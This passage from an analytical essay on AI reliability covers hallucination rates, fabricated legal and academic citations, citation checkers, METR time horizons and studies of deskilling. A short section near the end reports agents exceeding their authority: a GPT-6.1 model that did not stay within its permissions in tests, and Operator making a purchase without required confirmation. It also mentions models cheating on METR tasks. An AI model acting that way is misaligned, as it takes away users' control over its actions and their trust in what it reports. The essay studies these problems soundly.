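These error rates are much higher than a user would see on ordinary questions, because the test leaves out easy ones. The method may also exaggerate progress, because Jackson and colleagues used 2025 models to check that the questions were hard enough, so the test may contain too many facts that those particular models didn't know. Memorised questions are a smaller worry, since the scores of 86 models differed by only 0.2 points on average between the questions Artificial Analysis has published and those it has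 kept private.

Figures from developers also show a fall, though they are harder to compare. Blake (2026), in *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls*, reports that the factual error rate on OpenAI's internal tests fell from 53.6% to 16.7% with GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI chose the questions, and about one response in six still contained an error.

### Invented citations in courts and journals

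Errors in finished work haven't fallen along with errors per answer. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving citations invented by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier. In one case, lawyers submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations, and sanctions exceeded $110,000. The article isn't a strong source, since the 4.2% in its title conflicts with the 11% that Artificial Analysis gave Carbon days earlier. But even a much smaller increase would show that falling error rates don't protect people who use models more and check them less.

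More lawyers may have used models, and more courts may have looked for invented citations, so the increase doesn't show that models became worse at citing cases. But it does count against the view that it's enough for answers to be quick to check, because a lawyer can look up a case in a minute or two and these lawyers apparently didn't.

Peer reviewers miss invented citations too. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) cites an audit by GPTZero, a company that makes tools for detecting AI-written text. The audit found invented citations in 53 (about 1.1%) of the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Another conference, ICLR 2026, used an automatic checker and rejected papers with confirmed invented citations, but reported that the checker also raised many false alarms.

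HALLMARK, first released in July 2026, tests such checkers on 2,526 references, some genuine and some with one of 14 kinds of error. The researchers made most of the faulty references by altering genuine ones. The table below applies the measured rates to 1,000 references, 20 of them faulty, a proportion the paper describes as realistic for a conference.

| Checker | Faulty references flagged (of 20) | Genuine references flagged (of 980) | Share of flags that are correct |
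|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 49 | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 158 | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18 | 688 | 3% |
| Rule-based program, then Sonnet 4.6 | 20 | 36 | 35% |

Most flags are false because genuine references far outnumber fake ones. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger conclude that a person must review every flag, and that the rate of false alarms largely determines whether a checker is practical. The result in the last row is probably too favourable, because they developed the rule-based program alongside the test.

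A checker can save a lot of work even if most of the references it flags are sound. With Sonnet 4.6, an editor would look up 176 references instead of 1,000 and still find 18 of the 20 faulty ones. With DeepSeek-V3.2, she would have to look up 706 to find the same number. Here too, a fallible model helps because a person can easily check its work, but only if she treats a flag as a reason to look up the reference and not as proof of misconduct.

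With access to databases, Sonnet 4.6 caught 99% of the faulty references but also flagged 43% of the genuine ones. The models tended to call a reference fake if a single database didn't list it, although each database leaves out many real papers. HALLMARK also tests only whether the details of a reference are correct. None of these checkers can show that a genuine paper fails to support the sentence that cites it, which is the error that search reduced least in HalluHard.

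### Whether factual errors can be eliminated

Some researchers argue that no amount of progress will remove factual errors. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Ziwei Xu and colleagues (2024) treat models as computer programs and imagine a list of all of them. They define a set of correct answers such that the first program is wrong on the first question, the second program on the second question, and so on. Every program on the list therefore gets at least one question wrong, however its developers trained it.

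Kalai and Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a pretrained model whose probabilities match its training text in a certain way must invent some facts of the kind that follow no pattern.

In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues reply that these errors are inevitable only for models straight out of pretraining. A system that used a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would be easy to build and would never state a falsehood. Xu and colleagues would still count each "I don't know" as a failure, because they count any response other than the right answer as one. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to, since a model can avoid false answers by declining, even though no model can answer every question correctly.

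Kalai's reply is right about what is possible, but hardly anyone would want to use the system in his example. In practice, a model's usefulness depends on how many right answers it must withhold to avoid giving wrong ones. The better it can tell them apart, the fewer it must withhold. In the simulation by Yona and colleagues described earlier, getting errors down to 5% meant withholding about half of the right answers. Gemini 4 Carbon's results are more encouraging. On very hard questions, it got 59% right, nine percentage points fewer than the most accurate model, and was wrong about 5% of the time.

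Search doesn't eliminate factual errors either. Kalai and colleagues note that tests that reward guessing still encourage a model to guess when a search finds nothing. Their theory also counts a long answer as an error if it contains a single falsehood, so longer answers are harder to get entirely right.

### The rate each threshold requires

The formulas from earlier sections show which error rates would matter. Suppose a professional needs ten minutes to find a fact herself and one minute to check a model's answer, and she catches 95% of wrong answers. If the model declines to answer, she finds the fact herself and loses almost no time, so the relevant error rate is the share of the model's answers that are wrong.

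| Cost of a missed error | Using the model with checking pays if its share of wrong answers is below | Dropping the checks pays if it is below |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 86% | 10.5% |
| 100 minutes | 62% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 minutes | 15% | 0.1% |

By this measure, even GPT-5, which got 56% of its answers wrong on the 2025 test, would have been worth using with checks unless missed errors were very harmful. For facts that are easy to check, models probably became reliable enough to augment human reasoning some time ago. In the last row, Carbon, at 7%, would be worth using, but Fable 5.1, at 24%, would not.

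The replacement threshold is much further away when missed errors waste more time. Carbon could work unchecked if each missed error wasted 20 minutes, but if each wasted 100 minutes, Carbon's share of wrong answers would have to fall to about a sixth of its present level. If that share halved every ten months, this would take a little over two years, although one year of results from one test is weak evidence for that forecast.

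Which model is better also depends on how much time a missed error wastes. If a missed error wastes 20 minutes, each question takes the professional an average of about 4.2 minutes with Fable 5.1 and 4.8 with Carbon, because Fable 5.1 answers more questions. If a missed error wastes 1,000 minutes, the averages are about 15 minutes with Fable 5.1 and 7 with Carbon, compared with 10 if she works alone.

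She could reasonably stop checking individual claims in long reports even while many reports still contained mistakes. If 1.2% of claims were wrong and the errors were independent, about 45% of 50-claim reports would contain at least one. She could accept that if she lost only 100 minutes to each mistake. But if a single invented precedent could ruin a court filing, she would need about 99.9% accuracy per claim for a 95% chance that a 50-claim filing had no errors.

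## How fast inconsistency and failure on long tasks are being overcome

Many long tasks can fail because of one bad step. An invented precedent can ruin a court filing, and a single error can stop a program from running or make a plan useless. Someone who gives a model such a task needs it to get every important step right each time she asks.

### Four ways to measure inconsistency

The simplest test of consistency is to give a model the same task several times. If the model succeeds on each run with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, it succeeds on all *k* runs with probability *p*^*k*. A model that succeeds 90% of the time would succeed on all of eight runs only about 43% of the time.

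| Success rate per run | Four out of four | Eight out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 41% | 17% |
| 90% | 66% | 43% |
| 99% | 96% | 92% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.2% |

The table describes repeated attempts at a single task. Across a set of tasks, two models with the same average success rate can differ widely in how often they solve a task on every attempt. A model that always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth also averages 90%, but it succeeds in all eight attempts on 90% of the tasks.

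Real models fall between these extremes. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on each of the mixed tasks, it would succeed eight times out of eight on about 33% of all the tasks. With an even chance on every task, it would do so on only 0.4%. But METR normally runs each task only six times, and a model that solves a task 90% of the time has about a 53% chance of six successes in a row. With more runs, GPT-5 would probably have failed at least once on some of the tasks it "always" solved.

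The second test, rewording the question, can miss a lot of inconsistency because Rabanser and colleagues compare only overall success rates. If the lawyer's model got 80 contracts right with one wording and a different set of 80 right with another, it would get a perfect score on this test even though its answers had changed on as many as 40 contracts. The researchers make similar comparisons after changing a date format, reordering the fields in a database, or making one of the model's tools fail.

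Another method uses questions whose answers constrain each other. A model that gives a 70% chance that a court will enforce a clause should give a 30% chance that it won't. If it gives 50% instead, at least one of the answers is wrong, and a lawyer can tell this without knowing what the court will do. This makes the tests useful for questions that nobody can answer yet. But a model can pass them and still be wrong if its mistakes are consistent with one another.

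Long conversations give a model more opportunities to change course. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies survival analysis, which medical researchers use to track how many patients are still alive after each month of a study. The paper gives each agent up to 20 steps and records the first step, if any, at which the agent makes a "claim" that ends its run. It also calculates the average number of steps agents last. If half stopped after ten steps and the rest lasted all 20, the average would be 15. The survival curve shows whether agents tend to stop early or late, which a single success rate doesn't show.

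### Whether consistency has kept up with accuracy

In the broadest comparison, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models on two sets of tasks. Over 24 months of releases, the models' overall reliability score barely improved, while their accuracy rose much faster. The reliability score averages consistency, robustness to changes such as rewording, and how well a model's confidence predicts its success. Models from the leading developers had similar scores, so the problem doesn't seem to be specific to one company.

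This way of scoring consistency may make progress look slower than it is. Constant failure scores as highly as constant success, so a model that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time drops from 1 to 0, although it has become more useful to someone who can check its work. If it improves until it always succeeds, it scores 1 again. As models improve, they solve old tasks more consistently but also start to solve harder tasks some of the time. These two changes can cancel out in the consistency score, even though the share of tasks solved on all eight attempts could be rising throughout.

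The score also counts some things that many users don't care about, such as whether a model takes the same actions in the same order on each run. This might matter a great deal to an auditor who has to retrace the steps, but not to a lawyer who only needs the finished analysis.

Even so, the result means that people who learned a model's weaknesses by using it can't assume a more accurate replacement will be easier to predict. The paper first appeared in February 2026, so it doesn't settle how consistent the strongest current models are.

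### Time horizons at different success rates

METR's time horizons are the longest record of how models do on long tasks. METR asks skilled people to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to how long the task takes people. The model's 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way. These lengths measure how difficult the tasks are, and models that succeed usually finish several times faster than people do.

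The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In January, METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (older set) | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (newer set) | 16 h or more | 3 h 6 min | 5.2 or more |

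The figures for Opus 4.5 appear in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, which reports that its 50% horizon was a record but its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models. Its 50% horizon rose slightly on the newer set, to 5 h 20 min. The 80% figure for Mythos Preview comes from a weak source, Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reads METR's chart as showing about four hours.

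By the thresholds worked out earlier, when a missed error costs ten times as much as doing the task by hand, a model is worth using with review if it succeeds more than 74% of the time, and without review if it succeeds more than 96% of the time. On METR's type of curve, we can calculate the task lengths for these success rates from a model's 50% and 80% horizons. Opus 4.5 would be worth using with review on tasks of up to about 48 minutes, and without review on tasks of up to about one minute. If Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is 16 hours, its limits are about 4.6 hours and 22 minutes. A model can therefore be useful on tasks that take several hours long before it is reliable enough to do them without review.

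Those limits are rough because the horizons are uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 on the older set ran from under two hours to 21 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6. Horizons this long are hard to estimate because the model solves almost every task in the set. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that set, so Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is best read as a lower bound. People had also completed only five of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, and METR estimated how long the rest would take them.

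The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data in several ways, allowing for uncertainty in the human times and for people who failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would have shifted the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

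Models may also improve less at real work than their longer horizons on METR's tasks suggest. These tasks have clear instructions, can be scored by a program, and don't involve dealing with other people. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that this makes even the 80% horizons easy to overinterpret. METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from real work and has found that models do worse on messier tasks.

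In a major update on 20 November 2026, METR reported that model capabilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly but getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The new tasks include longer and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff didn't consider any of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. People may go on contributing to these kinds of work for some time, and they would also find it hard to check a model's answers quickly.

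### A constant chance of failure

Nobody has measured a 99% horizon. METR says measuring one would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and time. A few faulty tasks would also distort the result. If the scoring were wrong on two tasks in 100, even a perfect model could not reach 99%. Estimates of the 99% horizon therefore depend on a theory of how success falls as tasks get longer.

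The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple one. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) suggested that a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, where a minute means the amount of work a person does in that time. Its chance of success then halves with each additional stretch of a certain length, much as a radioactive substance decays. That length is the 50% horizon, *h*, and the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

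2^(−*t*/*h*)

Setting this equal to 80% gives a *t* of 0.32*h*, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. Setting it equal to 99% gives 0.0145*h*, or about one seventieth. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% chance of completing a task of just over five hours, and a 99% chance of completing a 14-minute task.

If all horizons grow at the same pace, the model also gives the delay between modest and high reliability. In the model, the 50% horizon is about 70 times the 99% horizon, so the 99% horizon must double about six times to reach the present 50% horizon. METR's measurements since 2023 imply a doubling time of 131 days, which makes the delay about two years. Its figure since 2024, 89 days, would shorten the delay to about a year and a half, while its average since 2019, 196 days, would extend it to more than three years.

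The two-year figure is a projection. It assumes that the doubling continues, that horizons at high success rates grow as fast as those at low ones, and that Ord's theory is right. The theory implies that 80% horizons are about three times shorter than 50% horizons, which researchers can check, and the measured gap is larger. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper by Kwa and colleagues (2025), found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. The ratio was nearly 11 for Opus 4.5 and at least five for Mythos Preview.

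Opus 4.5's results are far from what the theory predicts. A task of 4 h 49 min contains almost 11 stretches of 27 minutes. If the model had an 80% chance of getting through each stretch, it would complete the whole task only about 9% of the time, but METR estimates 50%. Either long tasks are unlike a chain of short ones, perhaps because the model can correct its mistakes, or some short tasks are surprisingly hard for it.

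Ord has since abandoned the constant failure rate, concluding that the chance of failure per minute falls as a task goes on (quoted in Zhao 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). Zhao also cites an analysis by Hamilton in which this chance fell for both models and people, but more steeply for people. If this is right, adding an hour to a task lowers a model's chance of success by less than Ord first thought, but shortening a task also raises it by less.

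Zhao argues that the curves can't establish even this. Suppose a model's chance of failing per minute is constant throughout each task, but much higher on half of all tasks than on the other half. Nearly all its successes on long tasks will then come from the half where it fails less often. Its average success rate will fall steeply at first and then more gently as tasks get longer, so someone who looked only at the average might think the model became less likely to fail as it worked.

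Repeated runs can help distinguish these explanations. If the chance of failure per minute is constant within each task, even if it differs between tasks, succeeding four times out of four is as hard as succeeding once on a task four times as long. The horizon for four successes out of four should then be four times shorter than the usual one. Zhao cites measurements by Merlet Echavarría in which it was only about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter on average. Repeated runs of the same task had the same outcome more often than they would if each task's failure rate were constant.

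In Zhao's analysis, data on five leading models from METR's older task set are evidence against both a constant and a falling failure rate, if several assumptions hold. On the newer set, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The chance of failure might really rise as a task goes on, or the time people need might be a poor guide to how hard a task is for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, provides some support for the second explanation. Among tasks that took people about two to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for the models.

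Agreement between runs is useful because a model that has succeeded on a task is likely to succeed on it again, but it also means that asking again will fix fewer errors.

### How long each "nine" takes

Engineers often count reliability in nines, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's AI team, argued in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that each further nine takes as much work as the last. If so, most of the work may remain after a demonstration succeeds 90% of the time. The opposing view is that the length of tasks models can complete is doubling so quickly and steadily that high reliability will arrive soon after modest reliability.

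The two views are closer than they sound. Each additional nine of reliability cuts failures tenfold. On Ord's model, for tasks much shorter than the horizon, that requires a tenfold increase in the horizon, or about 3.3 doublings. Each nine therefore takes the same amount of progress, as Karpathy says, and at four months per doubling it takes about 13 months. The two sides disagree about how long that progress takes.

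METR's curves imply a longer wait, because their 80% horizons are further below their 50% horizons. The next table is based on the assumption that a model's curve keeps its shape while its horizons double every four months.

| Ratio of the 50% to the 80% horizon | Ratio of the 50% to the 99% horizon | Doublings needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (Ord's model) | 69 | 6.1 | 2.0 years |
| 4 (lower end in Kwa and colleagues) | 99 | 6.6 | 2.2 years |
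| 5.2 (Mythos Preview) | 230 | 7.8 | 2.6 years |
| 6 (upper end in Kwa and colleagues) | 380 | 8.6 | 2.9 years |
| 10.7 (Opus 4.5) | 2,600 | 11.3 | 3.8 years |

Based on the last row, Opus 4.5's 99% horizon would be about seven seconds, which seems implausibly short. A few strange failures on short tasks can flatten the curve. Zhao cites work by Moss in which accounting for tasks that were unusually hard or easy for their length changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

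Some work needs far more than 99% reliability. Rabanser and colleagues mention an engineering standard whose strictest level requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below one in 100,000. Reaching that level from 99% takes three more nines, or about ten more doublings on Ord's model. Even if each doubling took four months, that would be more than three years.

The optimistic view depends most heavily on time horizons at high success rates growing as fast as those at low ones, and on METR's tasks they generally have. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 207 days for the 50% horizon and 204 days for the 80% horizon, and METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. Between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon grew nearly sevenfold, though the two figures come from different sets of tasks. Fithian's result also suggests that once the 99%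 horizon reaches two minutes, it could grow quickly to 30 minutes, or about four doublings, because longer tasks in that range are hardly harder for models. Later doublings would be slower.

Results on real work are less encouraging. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often coding agents completed research tasks for the company's staff without help.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
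|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures don't fit a constant chance of failure either. If it were constant, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so the success rate would have fallen from 46% on the shorter tasks to about 21% on the longer ones.

These percentages also suggest that reliability on short tasks improved much less than the headline figure. Fitting a curve of METR's type to them, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical task lengths, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, close to METR's trend. But the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Small changes in the four percentages would alter the 80% estimates a good deal, because they lie well outside the range of the data. Still, Naam also arrives at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after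 allowing for ambiguous requests and broken tools, and about nine minutes for similar data from Google. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolating METR's chart would predict.

There are other possible explanations. METR's times come from people new to a task, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster, so the same job counts as shorter inside a company. But Naam's gaps are larger, at 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. The tasks may also have changed. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article, reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have given agents different work as the models improved. If staff saved their hardest short jobs for the agents, the 80% horizon would look worse than it was.

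The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored the training of a model, but only 25% of the time when they wrote code for the systems that run finished models. If the ratio of review time to working time were the same as in GDPval, using an agent and checking its work would easily save time on the monitoring but fall just short of saving time on the code. Knowing the success rate for each kind of work therefore helps a researcher decide when to use an agent more than a single time horizon would.

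For now, evidence from well-defined tasks better supports the steady-doubling view, while evidence from ordinary work better supports Karpathy's. Someone deciding whether to keep checking a model should give more weight to the evidence from ordinary work, because it comes from tasks more like their own.

### When a capable model exceeds its authority

A model can also become more capable without becoming safer to leave unsupervised. In September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model didn't reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

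The press report describes a clear case of a company judging that a new version of its strongest model wasn't dependable enough to release, though one report is little evidence of how common the problem is. Rabanser and colleagues give an earlier example, in which OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without asking for the required confirmation.

Time horizons don't measure this kind of reliability well. METR's reviewers look for runs in which a model cheated, but the horizon depends on whether the model completed the task, and a model could complete it while also doing something nobody wanted.

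This adds to the work of checking. A lawyer who reads an agent's analysis of a contract can judge whether it is sound, but she couldn't tell from it that the agent had also emailed the other side to ask about a clause. She would have to look through a record of everything the agent did, or limit beforehand what it could do.

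## Whether relying on a model weakens the reasoning it is meant to help

A lawyer can follow a record of what an agent did, or find the flaw in its analysis of a contract, because she has done that kind of work herself. A reliable model leaves her less of that work to do. Suppose she reviews 200 outputs a year, catches 80% of the bad ones, and redoes those tasks by hand. If the model is right 74% of the time, she gets 52 bad outputs a year and redoes about 42 tasks, compared with eight bad outputs and about six redone tasks if it is right 96% of the time. If her skill depends on practice, a better model could gradually make her a worse checker, which matters because the reliability she needs from the model depends heavily on how well she checks.

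### The ironies of automation

This worry is older than language models. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where engineers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to a human operator. The operator is usually left to watch the system and take over when it fails.

Monitoring an automated plant and taking over when something goes wrong both depend on skills the operator no longer uses. After years of monitoring, an experienced operator may become an inexperienced one again, yet taking over requires more skill than usual. Her knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never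 acquire.

After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can't keep her attention on a display where very little happens. Making her write down the readings doesn't solve this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If engineers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than she does, it is unclear how she could tell which of its decisions to accept. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

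Some of this applies less to language models. A lawyer who reviews contracts with a model reads every output instead of waiting for a rare alarm, and she doesn't have to react within seconds. But she could still lose skills she no longer practises, and a lawyer who trained with a model might never have learned them.

### Learning with a model

Studies of this question measure how well people perform with the aid, how well they perform after losing it, and how well they catch its mistakes. Only the last of these directly measures whether people can check a model's work. Performance after losing the aid is indirect evidence, because someone who can't do a task will often struggle to see where a model went wrong. Performance with the aid can be misleading, because people may do better while learning less.

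*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) found this in a field experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils. According to PsyPost, the experiment took place in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, pupils solved practice problems and then took an exam without any help. The researchers randomly assigned pupils to practise with an ordinary chat version of GPT-4, a version that teachers had helped turn into a tutor, or only their notes and textbook.

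The ordinary version raised practice grades by 48% and the tutor by 127%. In the exam, pupils who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. The tutor largely avoided this harm, but it evidently didn't improve what pupils could do alone nearly as much as it improved their practice grades.

Many pupils had simply asked for the answer. They may also have learned wrong methods, because the chatbot solved only about half of the problems correctly, according to The Hechinger Report. A more reliable model would teach fewer wrong methods, but it would also make copying more rewarding, so the experiment can't show whether better models would do more or less harm. Knowledge at Wharton reports that pupils who used AI were also too optimistic about how much they had learned. People who don't notice they have learned less have no reason to check more carefully.

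Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied adults learning something new for work. In their experiment at Anthropic, 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half had access to an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The programmers with AI did not finish significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. However, everyone with AI completed the second task, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

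The quiz comes closer than the school exam to measuring how well people can check a model's work, because some questions required them to find errors in code. The gap between the groups was largest on those questions. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI made more mistakes during the tasks and learned from fixing them. But the gap was smallest on questions about reading code, which reviewers also have to do. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the errors in the quiz were not ones the assistant had made.

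How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then let it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
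| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The groups were very small, and because people chose their own approach, the more curious or capable programmers may have chosen the better approaches. Still, those who asked the assistant only about concepts scored about as well as people who worked without AI, and took only two and a half minutes longer than those who let the assistant do everything.

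Later work suggests the same. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, and then alone again. They asked for help more often when it was cheaper, and those who asked did worse once it was no longer available. This is weaker evidence than a comparison between randomly assigned groups, because people who ask for help may differ from those who don't.

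These experiments last minutes or weeks, and they measure how much people learn, not whether experts forget what they already know.

### Whether experts lose skills

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths that could become cancer. AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen. They aren't language models, but the doctor has the same choice as a language model user between doing the work herself and relying on the aid.

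Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the centres introduced AI, they switched it on or off depending on the date of the examination. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before AI arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, the kind of growth they most want to remove, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

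A larger Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations from 2021 to 2025, before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. The trial counted the examinations in which doctors found a growth at least 5 mm across.

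| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

(The last two Polish figures come from the same three months. The apparent lasting gain among less experienced Norwegian doctors disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients and other factors.)

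The first row gives a reason to doubt that lost skill explains the Polish result. AI usually raises detection, yet Polish doctors found fewer adenomas with AI than they had without it a few months earlier. Something else may have lowered detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues report that Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients may have been different, and the doctors may have been busier. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but couldn't adjust for every difference.

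The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma without AI fell by 31% (95% confidence interval 11% to 47%). For experienced doctors in Norway, the odds of finding a growth were 7% lower after AI than before it (interval from 24% lower to 12% higher). A fall of 11% to 24% lies within both intervals, although the studies counted different growths. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

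A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors at one centre for three years and analysed more than 4,700 examinations. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, the doctors' unaided detection did not decline, and those already good at finding adenomas improved. Some caution is needed because the team included developers of the AI system. But the evidence that experienced doctors lose their skills is now considerably weaker than it looked in 2025.

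None of these studies measured how well doctors caught the AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion*, the medical review mentioned earlier, concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or weakly designed ones and can't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

### What people do at work

The evidence from offices is mostly self-reported. Shen and Tamkin cite a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, in which knowledge workers reported less mental effort and lower confidence when they used generative AI. They point out that such surveys are observational and may not show what AI caused. Workers may also have wanted the tool to reduce their effort, and their reports of less effort don't show whether they could still do the work alone or would notice a wrong answer.

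In a newer survey about particular activities, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), software developers reported less deep focus with AI, less use of a debugger to step through code, and somewhat less reviewing of one another's code. They also lost track more often of what their code was supposed to do. But they reported finding and fixing bugs about as much as before. If AI now does more of the diagnosis, developers could fix as many bugs as ever while losing the practice they would need to find bugs that the AI had introduced. The survey doesn't show whether this is happening.

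Output alone is therefore a poor guide to skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest site that doesn't enforce any restriction on AI, from 2018 to 2025, and linked them to two international competitions that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. Its results are consistent with the qualifying rounds admitting people who use AI to add to their practice and excluding those who use it instead of practising, although both groups may produce equally good work with AI. An employer may need its own test without AI to find out which staff can still check a model's code.

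*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that controlled studies can measure learning but are small, while AI companies' usage records are large but don't show what people learned. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

### What lost skill would do to the thresholds

The formula for missed errors shows how much it would matter if people became worse at checking a model's work. As before, a task takes 404 minutes by hand, a review takes 109, and a missed error loses ten times as much time as doing the task by hand.

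| Share of bad outputs caught | Using the model with review beats working alone above | Dropping review pays above |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | 96% |
| 65% | 82% | 95% |
| 50% | 87% | 94% |
| 35% | 89% | 91% |

If the professional's skill fades until she catches 50% of bad outputs instead of 80%, the model has to be right 87% of the time to help her, up from 74%. A model that is right 80% of the time would go from saving her about 69 minutes per task to adding about 149 minutes.

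Fading skill also brings replacement closer, because a reviewer who catches fewer bad outputs adds less value. The model's failure rate has to halve almost three times between the two thresholds if she catches 80% of bad outputs, but only a little more than once if she catches 50%. If failure rates fall steadily, a drop from 80% to 50% therefore more than halves the period in which she and the model should work together.

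These figures are illustrative, since no study described here has shown professionals losing that much of their ability to catch errors. Better models could also make up for the loss. Halving the model's failure rate would roughly offset the fall from 80% to 50%.

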